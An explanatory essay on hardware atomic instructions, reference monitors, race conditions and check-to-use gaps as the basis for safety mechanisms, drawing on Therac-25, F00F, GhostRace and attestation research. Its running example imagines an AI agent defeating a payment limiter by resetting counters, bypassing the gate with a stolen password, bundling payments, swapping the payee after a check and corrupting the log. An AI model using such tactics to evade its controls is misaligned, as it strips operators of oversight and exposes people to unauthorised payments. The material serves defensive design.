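# Hardware atomic operations as a trust base for safety mechanisms

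## What a safety mechanism has to trust

A safety mechanism is a part of a system meant to prevent or stop harmful actions by the rest of it. Examples include a speed governor on an engine and a program that blocks an AI agent's payments after the first hundred. When the mechanism is ordinary software, it shares a processor and memory with the software it restrains, which may be able to alter it. Engineers therefore move parts of the mechanism into hardware. They use atomic instructions (which read and change a memory location in one indivisible step), code that nothing can interrupt, counters that only go up, and separate processors or enclaves (regions of memory that the processor shields even from the operating system). Each gives one narrow guarantee, and it is easy to credit one with a guarantee that only another gives.

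### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 could treat with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam, either magnets to spread the electrons or a target and filter for X-rays. X-ray mode needs roughly 100 times the beam current of electron mode, so a turntable in the wrong position can expose the patient to the beam at full strength. The earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically block an action until a condition is met. Its computer "merely added convenience" to hardware that could work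 alone. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware safeguards.

Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after radiation overdoses in March and April 1986. Both times the operator had typed "x" for X-ray, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and returned to the command line, all within 8 seconds. One software routine had already read the X-ray setting and begun to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It checked for edits only at the start of that period, so it missed the change. A separate task did read the new setting and positioned the turntable for electrons. The beam parameters were still set for X-rays, and no part of the software checked that the two matched. This is a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent tasks happen to run. Simulations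 put the first patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 he was prescribed.

The overdose of January 1987, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte variable called Class3 was nonzero. The program added one to Class3 on every pass through a setup routine, which ran several hundred times per treatment. A byte holds at most 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full energy with no target in place. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL fixed the error by storing a fixed nonzero value in Class3 instead of adding one each time. Nobody has established which software errors, if any, caused the other three accidents.

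The Therac-20 contained the Tyler bug too. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever new students arrived, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited the treatment settings. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was a nuisance but hurt nobody. Few accidents allow a comparison this close to a controlled one, although it covers only the Tyler bug.

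AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors, yet gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹. After the accidents, the company added a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shuts the beam off after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software is doing. Leveson and Turner warn against naming any single cause, and include poor management and poor follow-up of incident reports among the causes. But they do conclude that software should never have sole responsibility for safety. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reports that software still often replaces hardware backups, and often controls the ones that remain. She also argues that nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. If she is right, hardware offers only limited protection, because an interlock enforces whatever condition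 its designers chose, even if that condition is wrong.

### From faulty software to hostile software

The Therac-25's software had bugs, but nobody was trying to get past its checks. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, deals with the harder case of a malicious user who has legitimate access to a shared computer and can program it. Such a user looks for a flaw that gives him control of the operating system, then adds to that system or temporarily replaces parts of it. Such an attack ends in software compromise, a state in which an attacker, or a program misbehaving for any reason, controls all software and memory that hardware does not protect.

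For the safety mechanism to hold in that state, its trusted computing base (TCB) must still work. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the guarantee. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is narrower and covers the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. The wider sense is more useful here because, according to NIST's *Roots of Trust*, a protection mechanism in software depends on every component underneath it, and a vulnerability in any of them can defeat it. The TCB of a 200-line limiter that runs as an ordinary program includes those 200 lines, the operating system, the drivers, the firmware and the processor. Anderson put the operating systems of 1972 at 100,000 instructions or more, and already thought them virtually impossible to validate.

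A chain of trust has to end at some component, which is called a root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust* describes roots of trust as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions. The definition in the standard ISO/IEC 11889, reproduced in AKIT's *root of trust* (an entry in an Estonian security glossary), requires the component to always behave as expected because nothing can detect its misbehaviour.

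According to the glossary in the National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025), a root of trust measures software and firmware and holds the secrets a system uses to attest to its own state. The common example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or protected firmware that holds keys, counters and measurements of the software that the machine started. A TPM is passive. It can help prove what happened, but it answers commands and cannot halt a payment by itself. An active root of trust can trigger an action, such as a reset or a power cut. The shutdown circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 was active in this sense.

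### The reference monitor

Anderson's defence against the malicious user was to send every access through one checkpoint. He called it a reference monitor. Whenever a running program refers to data, to another program or to a device, the monitor compares the reference with what that program's user may do, including whether the user may only read or also write. Any implementation, he wrote, has to meet three requirements:

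1. It must be tamperproof.
2. It must always be invoked, for the operating system's own code as well as for users' programs.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

The Therac-25's turntable check failed the second requirement once in every 256 passes. The machine also illustrates the third requirement. AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. The consultant found no improper execution path but could not be highly confident in the code, because it was complex and relied heavily on variables, and time for the inspection was short. AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

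Processors offer two basic tools for building a reference monitor. One is the privilege level. On the two-state machines that Anderson described, user programs ran in an ordinary state and the operating system in a supervisory state, and only supervisory code could perform input and output or change the limits on memory access. User programs had to call operating-system services for these operations, and those services ran in the supervisory state. Current processors usually add another level for a hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems on one machine. Privilege levels keep a user program from taking over the operating system directly, but they don't help once an attacker exploits a flaw in the operating system, because the attacker then gains all of its privileges. Anderson complained that services ran with full privilege even when they needed very little of it.

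The other tool is memory protection, which determines the addresses that a program may read or write. Some machines of Anderson's time used bounds registers, which hold the lowest and highest addresses open to the running program, and the processor compares every reference with them. IBM's 360 and 370 gave each block of memory a protection key, and a program needed the matching key to write there. Processors today mostly rely on page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory and mark each page as readable, writable or executable. The operating system still sets the limits, as it did then. In 1972 it mostly ran with the checks suspended so that it could reach all of memory. Memory protection can therefore stop an AI agent's program from overwriting a safety mechanism's counter, but only until the agent controls the operating system.

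### The payment limiter

The rest of the discussion uses the example of an AI agent that may make at most 100 payments and that an operator can stop sooner. The limiter has six parts.

| Part | Contents | Job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter | Number of payments so far, starting at 0 | Goes up by one for each payment |
| Limit | The number 100 | Sets the highest value the counter may reach |
| Stop flag | One bit, clear at the start | Halts all further payments once the operator sets it |
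| Gate | Code in front of the payment service | Checks each request, then forwards or refuses it |
| Rule file | Acceptable payees and amounts | Gives the gate its conditions for a single payment |
| Log | Every request and decision | Lets people reconstruct what happened |

The agent sends a request to the gate. The gate reads the stop flag, compares the request with the rule file, and compares the counter with the limit. If all three checks pass, the gate adds one to the counter, forwards the payment and writes a line in the log. If *c* is the value of the counter and *n* is the number of payments that have passed the gate, the guarantee is that *n* ≤ *c* ≤ 100 at every moment, and that *n* stops rising once the operator has set the flag.

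The split between rule file and gate follows the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals*, which separates the specification of who may do what from the monitor that enforces it. An operator can then change a rule without changing the gate, but the rule file must also be protected. The log is included because of cases like the 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, which AECL blamed on a switch failure it could never reproduce. Leveson and Turner point out that without saved internal state, nobody can tell whether the sensor, the software or the actuator was at fault.

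As ordinary software, the limiter does not keep its guarantee against a capable adversary. Later sections attack it and repair it part by part.

### Five ways to defeat it

If the agent can write and run code on the machine that hosts the limiter, it can change the limiter's code, for example by replacing the gate's comparison with one that always permits the payment. It can also change the data instead, by resetting the counter to 0, raising the limit, clearing the stop flag, or adding a payee to the rule file. Changing the data is harder to detect because inspecting the gate's code won't reveal it.

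The agent can also stop the limiter from running. If the system's designers chose to let payments through when the gate does not respond, the agent might crash the gate or starve it of processor time. In the Therac-25, the Class3 overflow accidentally kept a safety check from running. Or the agent can bypass the limiter by calling the payment service directly, if it finds the service's password in a configuration file. The gate would still work correctly, but its counter would stay at 3 even after 200 payments.

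The remaining way to defeat the limiter is to feed it false inputs. An agent could bundle fifty transfers into one request that the gate counts as a single payment. At Tyler, the false input came from the machine's radiation sensors, which the intense beam had saturated. The console showed 6 of 202 units delivered when the patient had received a massive overdose, and the operator pressed the key to proceed.

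Anderson's requirements deal with most of this list. A tamperproof monitor resists changes to its code and data, and one that always runs cannot be stopped or avoided. None of the three requirements covers false inputs. The note in ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a telecommunications glossary entry, comes closer to covering them, since it makes enforcement also depend on correct input of the policy's parameters. Hardware protection can keep a counter's stored number from changing, but it cannot ensure that the number was true when it arrived.

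### Three meanings of "atomic"

Writers on these mechanisms use "atomic" for three properties, and a limiter can have any one of them without the others.

In its narrowest sense, "atomic" describes a single processor instruction that reads and changes a memory location with no other access in between. If a counter that limits an agent to 100 payments stands at 99, two simultaneous requests can both read 99 before either writes 100. Both then pass, and the agent makes 101 payments. An atomic instruction can prevent this, but it can't stop the agent from overwriting the counter afterwards.

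"Atomic" can also describe a whole block of code that runs from its first instruction to its last without interference. The hardware has to enforce this property, which is more fully called uninterruptible execution. It would keep the agent from suspending the gate halfway through its checks, but not from calling the payment service by another path.

In its widest use, "atomic" covers a check together with the action it permits, so that the condition cannot change between the two. Engineers call the interval between check and action the check-to-use gap, or TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). If the operator sets the stop flag just after the gate has read it and the payment still goes out, the limiter has failed, even if every instruction involved was atomic.

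Leveson and Turner observe that the "test" and "set" of the Therac-25's shared variables were not indivisible operations, and that the resulting race conditions played an important part in the accidents. At Tyler, though, the gap between reading the prescription and firing the beam lasted about 8 seconds, and an atomic instruction on any one of those variables would not have closed it. The machine needed a check at the moment of firing, which the protective circuits provided on the Therac-20.

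## Atomic memory instructions

Two simultaneous requests can take the agent past 100 payments because an ordinary program adds one to the counter in three steps. It reads the number from memory, adds one inside the processor and writes the result back. Another program can access the counter between the read and the write. In the table below, two copies of the gate, processes A and B, run on separate processor cores, and each receives a request after 99 payments.

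| Step | Process A | Process B | Counter | Payments made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads 99 | | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | | Reads 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | Passes the check, writes 100 | | 100 | 99 |
| 4 | | Passes the check, writes 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 5 | Pays | | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | | Pays | 100 | 101 |

The counter ends at 100 after 101 payments. Programmers call this a lost update, because one of the two additions has vanished. Each read and each write in the table was indivisible. According to *Multiple-Processor Management*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, all Intel processors since the 486 guarantee this for a properly aligned byte, word or doubleword. The guarantee doesn't prevent lost updates, because it covers the read and the write as two separate operations.

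A slow process can allow many extra payments, not just one. If B reads 10 and then pauses while other copies of the gate take the counter to 90, B's write sets it back to 11. The agent has now made 91 payments and can make another 89, for a total of 180. An agent that can influence when the gate's processes run could do this repeatedly.

### The instructions

Test-and-set writes 1 to a memory location and returns the previous value. It suits locks, where 0 means free and 1 means taken. A process that gets 0 holds the lock, and a process that gets 1 has to try again. On Intel's x86 processors, programmers commonly used the exchange instruction XCHG for this, as Microsoft's *The Intel 80386, part 10* explains. If every copy of the gate takes the lock before it reads the counter and frees it after writing, no update gets lost.

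Fetch-and-add adds a number to a location and returns the old value, so the gate needs no lock. The gate adds one to the counter, then forwards the payment only if the old value was below 100. A gets 99 and forwards its payment, while B gets 100 and refuses. Refused requests also raise the counter, so it can eventually roll over to zero, as Class3 did in the Therac-25. A one-byte counter would start permitting payments again at the 257th request. At a million requests per second, a 32-bit counter would roll over after about 72 minutes and a 64-bit counter after more than 500,000 years.

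Compare-and-swap (CAS) takes a location, an expected old value and a new value. It writes the new value only if the location still holds the expected one, and it returns the value it read there.

Load-linked/store-conditional splits the work between two instructions. The first reads a location and makes the processor watch it. The second writes to the location only if no other core has written there in the meantime, and reports whether it succeeded. Arm (2017) calls its versions load-exclusive and store-exclusive. The designers of RISC-V, an open instruction set, chose this pair over CAS. RISC-V's *"A" Extension for Atomic Instructions, Version 2.1* gives the ABA problem as one reason: CAS compares only values, so it can't detect that a location has gone from A to B and back to A. The payment counter only goes up in normal operation, so old values don't come back and CAS is safe for it. The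 RISC-V document also builds a CAS out of the pair, in as few as four instructions.

### The compare-and-swap loop

With CAS, each copy of the gate runs this loop:

```
repeat:
    c = counter
    if c >= 100: refuse the request and stop
    found = compare_and_swap(counter, expected = c, new = c + 1)
    if found == c: forward the payment and stop
```

The interleaving that caused the lost update now goes differently.

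| Step | Process A | Process B | Counter | Payments made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads 99 | | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | | Reads 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | CAS from 99 to 100 succeeds | | 100 | 99 |
| 4 | | CAS from 99 to 100 fails and returns 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 5 | Pays | | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | | Reads 100 and refuses | 100 | 100 |

The slow process that read 10 fails in the same way, because the counter holds 90 by the time the process tries to write 11. With load-linked/store-conditional, B's store would fail at step 4 because A had written to the counter since B's read.

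The gate raises the counter before it forwards the payment, so the number of payments never exceeds the count. If a process crashes between the two steps, the count includes a payment that never went out. The agent can then make only 99 payments instead of 100, which is the safer error.

### Cache coherence and memory ordering

Each core keeps copies of recently used memory in its own cache, so several copies of the counter can exist at once. A cache coherence protocol keeps them consistent. Snyder (1999) calls a memory system coherent if all operations on any one location fit into a single serial order, in which each processor's operations appear in the order it issued them and every read returns the last value written. In many designs, a core must obtain the only valid copy of a cache line, the block of memory that caches move as a unit, before it can write to that line, so the other cores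 discard their copies. For an atomic instruction, the core keeps the line until it has finished both the read and the write, and any other core that needs the counter has to wait.

On Intel's 386, 486 and Pentium processors, a locked instruction asserted a signal that blocked every other processor's requests for the memory bus, including requests for unrelated data. Processors since the P6 family generally lock only the cache when it already holds the data being accessed, according to *LOCK*, the Intel manual's entry on the prefix that marks locked instructions.

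Processors still use the bus lock in some cases, such as an atomic operation on data that straddles two cache lines. According to *Bus lock detection and handling* (Yu and Luck, 2021), part of the Linux kernel documentation, a bus lock typically takes thousands of cycles more than an atomic operation within one line. It also slows the other cores, so an untrusted program can delay the gate without accessing the counter. On processors that detect bus locks, Linux can warn about the program, kill it or throttle it. A cap of 1,000 bus locks per second keeps the slowdown to about 0.35% on a 2 GHz processor.

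Coherence orders accesses to each location but not across locations. On many processors, other cores can see accesses to different locations out of program order. The CAS loop still keeps an accurate count because the count is stored in a single location. A lock involves two locations, the lock and the counter. If another core sees the lock become free before it sees the new count, it can take the lock, read 99 again and lose an update, even though only one core held the lock at a time.

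To prevent this, a program marks the instruction that takes the lock as an "acquire", so that later accesses can't move ahead of it. It marks the instruction that frees the lock as a "release", so that earlier accesses can't move behind it. On RISC-V, these marks can order accesses to memory or accesses to devices, but not one kind relative to the other. A gate that sends payments through a network card therefore needs a separate fence instruction to ensure that the counter's update comes before the send.

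### Herlihy's hierarchy

Fetch-and-add and CAS both repair the counter, but they differ greatly in power. Herlihy showed how much in *Wait-Free Synchronization* (1991) by asking which operations can solve the consensus problem, in which several processes each start with a value and must all agree on one of those values. The solution must also be wait-free, meaning that each process finishes in a finite number of its own steps, however slow the others are and even if they halt.

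The consensus number of an operation is the largest number of processes for which it can solve the consensus problem with the help of plain reads and writes.

| Consensus number | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Plain reads and writes |
| 2 | Test-and-set, swap, fetch-and-add; also queues and stacks |
| 2*m* − 2 | Writing to *m* locations in one atomic step |
| No finite bound | CAS, memory-to-memory move and swap |

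Load-linked/store-conditional belongs in the last row too, since it can implement CAS.

For plain reads and writes, Herlihy's proof starts by supposing that two processes, P and Q, could reach agreement. When they start with different values, either outcome is possible. The protocol has to end, so it must at some point reach a state where the outcome is still open but the next step of either process will settle it. Say that P's step would lead to the value *x* and Q's to a different value, *y*. There are three cases:

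1. One step is a read, say P's. A read leaves shared memory unchanged, so if Q then runs alone, it ends with *y* exactly as it would have without P's read. But P's step was supposed to settle on *x*.
2. P and Q write to different locations. Memory looks the same whichever write comes first, yet one order should lead to *x* and the other to *y*.
3. P and Q write to the same location. If Q writes first and P second, P's value replaces Q's. When P then runs alone, it behaves as if Q had never written, and ends with *x* when it should end with *y*.

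Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such protocol exists. The result covers only deterministic programs. Processes that make random choices can reach agreement with plain reads and writes in a finite expected number of steps.

The limiter shows why fetch-and-add can solve consensus for two processes but not three. When two processes compete for the 100th payment, the one that gets 99 back has won. The other gets 100 back, which means its only rival won. With three processes, a loser can't determine which of the other two won, and it can't wait for an announcement because the winner may have halted. Herlihy's general proof uses the fact that additions give the same total in either order, so a third process finds the same number whichever of the other two went first.

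With CAS, the processes share a location that starts out empty. Each one tries to replace "empty" with its own value. The first succeeds, and every later attempt fails and returns the winner's value. The method contains no loop and works for any number of processes.

Herlihy also proved that an operation with consensus number *n* or higher can build a wait-free version of any shared data structure for *n* processes. This disproved an earlier conjecture that fetch-and-add was universal in this sense. Fetch-and-add is enough for counting to 100. But if the limiter's log is a single ordered log that several copies of the gate can all append to and read, it can serve as Herlihy's "augmented queue", which has no finite consensus number. A wait-free version of that log for three or more processes therefore needs CAS or something equally strong.

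### Locks that a process never releases

Herlihy avoided locks because a process holding one may halt, or be delayed by a page fault or the end of its time slice, and the other processes then have to wait. A compromised process that shares a lock with the gate can make the gate wait on purpose by taking the lock and keeping it.

If the gate refuses all requests when it can't get the lock, the agent has only blocked its own payments. If it lets requests through after a timeout, the agent has removed the limit. In either case, the operator may be unable to set the stop flag if the command that sets it needs the same lock.

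The CAS loop leaves nothing locked when a process halts. Such loops are not always wait-free, because one process might fail repeatedly while others succeed. The payment limiter's loop is wait-free as long as every process uses it correctly. An attempt fails only when another process has raised the counter. That can happen at most 100 times, after which every process reads 100 and refuses the payment.

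That bound disappears once a hostile process can write to the counter, since it can keep changing the value and make the gate retry forever. On RISC-V, writing to a neighbouring variable could be enough to stall the gate. RISC-V guarantees eventual progress for short retry loops only if other cores don't keep writing to the watched region, and a chip may watch a region larger than the counter. Intel leaves fairness between competing processes entirely to software.

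Locks can be built without atomic instructions. Gary Peterson's 1981 algorithm uses two flags, one for each process, and a shared "turn" variable. A process raises its flag, gives the turn to the other process, and waits while the other's flag is up and the turn is still the other's. Leslie Lamport's 1974 bakery algorithm handles any number of processes. Each process takes a number higher than any it reads from the others, then waits for those with lower numbers to finish. A fixed rule breaks ties. Either algorithm would prevent the lost update between A and B.

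This is consistent with Herlihy's result, because both algorithms make one process wait for another. Fetzer (2020), in *The Relative Power of Synchronization Operations*, notes that plain reads and writes can implement mutual exclusion, and gives the usual objection that a thread could halt while holding the lock. Software locks remain useful on small processors that lack atomic instructions. On most current multicore processors they also need fences, because otherwise a core may read the other process's flag before its own raised flag becomes visible, and both processes can enter the critical section.

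### Atomicity is not authority

An atomic instruction does not control which programs can access a memory location. A compromised process with write access to the counter can reset it to 0 with an ordinary write. The gate's next CAS then correctly changes 0 to 1, and the agent gets another 100 payments. Cache coherence makes this slightly worse by ensuring that every core reads the false value.

Herlihy's theorems don't cover this attack. In his model, only a fixed set of operations can change each shared object. Processes may halt without warning or run at any speed, but they follow the protocol while they run. His proof for CAS depends on this because the winner's value must stay in place, and a single stray write would break the agreement.

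Atomic instructions obey memory protection like other instructions. RISC-V, for example, requires a store-conditional to pass memory permission checks to complete. So the limiter needs CAS to keep its own processes from miscounting, and some way to keep the agent's processes from writing to the counter. That could be isolated memory, or hardware that prevents anything from lowering a count or clearing a latch.

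### The Pentium F00F bug

Atomic instructions can also be faulty. In November 1997 an anonymous post to a Linux newsgroup revealed that one malformed instruction would freeze any computer with a Pentium processor. The instruction was a locked compare-and-exchange with a register as its target, where only a memory location is valid. Its nickname, F00F, comes from the start of its machine code.

In *Pentium processor invalid instruction erratum*, Aleph One (1997) forwarded Intel's technical description to the security mailing list Bugtraq. The processor should have rejected the invalid instruction and called the operating system's error routine. Instead, the bus stayed locked, the routine might never start, and the system hung. The bug affected the Pentium, the Pentium MMX and their OverDrive versions, but not the 486, the Pentium Pro or the Pentium II.

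The instruction needed no special privilege, so any user of a shared server could bring it down for everyone, as Dr. Dobb's pointed out in *The Pentium F00F Bug* (1998). But Intel said the bug corrupted no data in memory, and Aleph One relayed Intel's assurance in *Software backgrounder* (1997) that files already saved to disk would survive a restart.

Within a week Intel published a workaround for operating systems. It caused a page fault when the processor tried to reach the error routine, which released the bus and returned control to the operating system. The reviewer at Dr. Dobb's found Intel's first version almost as bad as the bug because it sent seven kinds of error through the page-fault code. He preferred a second version that didn't affect most of them.

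A freeze is fairly harmless for the payment limiter, because a frozen machine sends no payments. But a safety mechanism that has to act, for instance by shutting off a radiation beam, must not freeze. On a Pentium, an unprivileged program could have frozen such a mechanism with a single instruction from the family that programmers use to keep shared data consistent.

### GhostRace

GhostRace concerns the step after the atomic instruction. A typical lock uses CAS to try to take the lock, then a conditional branch that enters the protected code only if CAS succeeded. To save time, modern processors predict the branch's outcome and start executing the predicted path before evaluating the condition. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results but leave traces in the caches that an attacker can measure. The Spectre attacks, public since 2018, exploit these traces.

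*GhostRace* (Ragab, Mambretti and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker can train the processor to predict that a thread has obtained any of the common locks in the Linux kernel when it hasn't. The thread then briefly runs the protected code while another thread still holds the lock. In a demonstration, an unprivileged program used this to read arbitrary kernel memory at 12 kilobytes per second.

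A scan of the kernel found 1,283 potentially exploitable places. The demonstration used one of them, in a driver for near-field communication (NFC) devices. The researchers tried three such devices and none ran the vulnerable code, so they added a system call to the kernel to reach it. They showed that the attack works on real kernel code, but not that attackers could reach that code on an unmodified machine.

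The attack leaks data but doesn't change it. Ragab and colleagues explain that on existing processors, a write becomes visible to other threads only once the processor has committed it, so a thread that enters the protected code speculatively can't alter anything for the rest of the system. The payment counter would stay correct. However, kernel memory may also hold the password for the payment service, and an agent that reads it can bypass the limiter.

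The attack needed a real gap in the kernel's execution between freeing memory and clearing the pointer to it. That gap was only eight instructions long, but the researchers held it open for as long as they liked. So even without speculative execution, it would be unwise to assume that the gap between reading a counter and writing it back is too short to exploit.

The researchers proposed stopping speculation inside every affected lock. Their patch took a few lines of code and slowed a standard set of Linux benchmarks by about 5% on average and at most about 14%. They considered this practical because Linux's default protections against such attacks slow the same benchmarks by 95%.

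The processor makers saw no need for new measures. AMD's *Speculative Race Conditions (SRCs)* (2024) refers developers to its earlier Spectre guidance, and Intel's *GhostRace* (2024) states that the existing guidance for the first Spectre variant is effective. A CERT Coordination Center note, *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to speculative race conditions* (2024), warns that processors vulnerable to that variant are likely also vulnerable to GhostRace. Both companies leave software developers to find and harden the dangerous branches. Ragab and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how completely developers have done this in a codebase as large as Linux.

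The Linux developers received the report in November 2023, according to IBM Research's *IBM and VU Amsterdam researchers reveal a new vulnerability* (2024). They had no immediate plans to adopt the general fix because it reduces performance. The paper opens with a remark on speculative race conditions by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, "There's security, and then there's just being ridiculous." The developers did limit the interrupt flooding that helped hold the gap open, but in the researchers' tests, even removing the flooding altogether did not rule out the attack.

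## The gap between a check and the action it permits

The payment limiter can count payments correctly and still send one to the wrong person. Suppose the agent writes each request into a block of memory that it shares with the gate, a common way to pass data between programs. The gate checks the request there, raises the counter, and then sends the payment using the details in the same block. Because the agent can still write to the block, it can change the recipient after the check and before the payment.

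| Step | Gate | Agent | Payee in shared memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | Requests $40 for Acme | Acme |
| 2 | Finds Acme in the rule file, logs an approval | | Acme |
| 3 | Raises the counter from 41 to 42 | Overwrites the payee | Mallory |
| 4 | Reads the block again and sends $40 | | Mallory |

Compare-and-swap (CAS) protects only the counter, and the payee is stored at a different address. A hostile agent can therefore change the payee after the check, while the counter stays correct, the rule file stays intact, and the log shows an approved payment to Acme. A lock wouldn't prevent this, because the agent can ignore it and write to that address anyway.

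### Files, wrappers and double fetches

The best-known cases of this check-to-use gap (TOCTOU) involve files. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) examines UNIX programs that run with full privileges on behalf of an ordinary user. Such a program first checks whether the user may write to a file, say /tmp/X, and then opens /tmp/X and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, the user can replace /tmp/X with a link to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, which it never checked. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw.

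Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions that an attack needs. The program must leave an interval between a check and an action that relies on it, and the attacker must be able to change what the check established. A path name easily meets the second condition because the system looks it up on every use, so anyone who can alter a directory along the path can redirect it. A file descriptor, the number a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name. A program that opens the file once and then checks and uses it only through the descriptor leaves no gap in which an attacker can redirect it to another file.

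Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, found the gap in a safety mechanism. A system-call wrapper intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and refuses those that break a policy. Wrappers seem to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor because they run inside the kernel's protection, every call passes through them, and they are small.

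System call wrappers failed because of how arguments reach the kernel. Simple values such as process numbers arrive in registers, and the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy. Longer arguments, such as file paths and network addresses, stay in the program's own memory, and the call passes only a pointer. The wrapper copies the data to check it, and the kernel later copies it again to act on it. Another thread of the program can change the data between the two copies.

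In a double fetch, privileged code reads the same untrusted memory twice and assumes that both reads return the same value. This can happen within a single routine, for instance when the kernel checks that a message's length fits a buffer and then reads the length again to copy the message. Even source code that reads the value once can be unsafe, because a compiler may turn one read into two unless the programmer prevents it.

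Watson attacked three wrapper systems. In one of them, 16 of the 23 wrappers he examined were vulnerable. The gap there often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, at most about 5 microseconds on his machine, yet his attacks succeeded every time. On a single-processor computer, he moved part of the arguments to disk, and the kernel slept for millions of cycles while fetching that part. One attack replaced an approved network address with a forbidden one. Another made the log record the wrong command, which hid everything the attacker did afterwards. The payment limiter's log therefore needs the same protection as the payee.

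### Software that changes after its measurement

Remote attestation, in which a device sends signed evidence of the software it has loaded, also leaves a gap, because the evidence describes the device only at the moment of measurement. Malware can replace the limiter's program, approve a few payments, restore the original and pass the next check. It can do this without the schedule of checks, because there is enough time to restore the original after a request for a measurement arrives.

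Measuring more often leaves the device less processor time for its ordinary work. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for a small microcontroller. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to arrive, act and leave, the device must start a new measurement before a million cycles of ordinary work have passed. Measuring 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles, so ordinary work gets less than 22% of the processor's time.

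RATA adds a small circuit that watches every write to program memory, whether from the processor or from a device with direct memory access, and stores the time of the latest write in a reserved location. Software can read this location, but an attempt to write there resets the device. Attestation covers the location, so the signed evidence includes the time of the last change. If that time is later than the last authorized update, somebody has altered the program, even if it looks correct now. This exposes malware that erases itself, because the erasure is also a write and updates the stored time.

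Many cheap devices have no trustworthy clock, so a second version of RATA uses the verifier's clock. Each attestation request includes a new number, called the challenge. If program memory has changed since the last attestation, the circuit stores the new challenge, and otherwise it keeps the old one. If the device returns the challenge from Tuesday's attestation, the program has not changed since then. The device must authenticate each request, or malware could submit an old challenge itself and replace the stored one with it.

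RATA builds on VRASED, an existing attestation design for microcontrollers. Compared with the unmodified processor, the combined design needs 1.4% more logic and registers in the version with a clock, and up to 4.8% more in the version without one. RATA also saves time when nothing has changed, because the device can attest the 32-byte record and skip the rest of program memory. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that this takes roughly 50 milliseconds on a device with 8 kilobytes of program memory, compared with 1 second under VRASED.

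RATA detects changes but does not prevent them. If someone replaced the gate's comparison for an afternoon, RATA would reveal it, but only after the payments had gone out. It also covers only program memory, so if an agent reset the payment counter to 0, which is stored as data, RATA's record would not change.

### AI agents that act on stale information

In the limiter example, the AI agent is the attacker. An agent can also be the victim, because it acts on its own earlier checks. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) might read a calendar, spend a few seconds generating text, and then book a slot that someone else has since taken.

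Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in AgentDojo, a set of tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and labelled them by hand. In 56 of these, one call reads something that a later call relies on being unchanged. The labels mark opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks. They then tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model.

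| Defence | How it works | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor halts any call that would complete such a pair | Caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own |
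| Fused tool calls | One combined tool replaces a risky pair, so the model does no reasoning in between | In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems inconsistent with the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83% of the tasks. A monitor that detects 14% of those plans would flag about 12% of all tasks, so the figure may count only detected vulnerabilities. If so, the true rate is much higher both before and after.

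Fusing the calls had by far the largest effect, but it only narrows the gap. At 3 gigahertz, a gap of 0.07 seconds is about 200 million cycles, and Watson's attacks never failed with a gap of 15,000. But his attacker ran on the same machine and started the call itself, whereas someone editing a shared calendar from elsewhere has to guess when to make the change.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. All ten failed on some of them. In one case, the user allowed a purchase at up to $600, but the price was $500 while the agent was planning and $700 by the time it clicked. Three agents that select buttons by their identity in the page's code, rather than by their position on the screen, handled pop-ups and shifting layouts. They still failed when the price changed, because the button's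 identity stayed the same.

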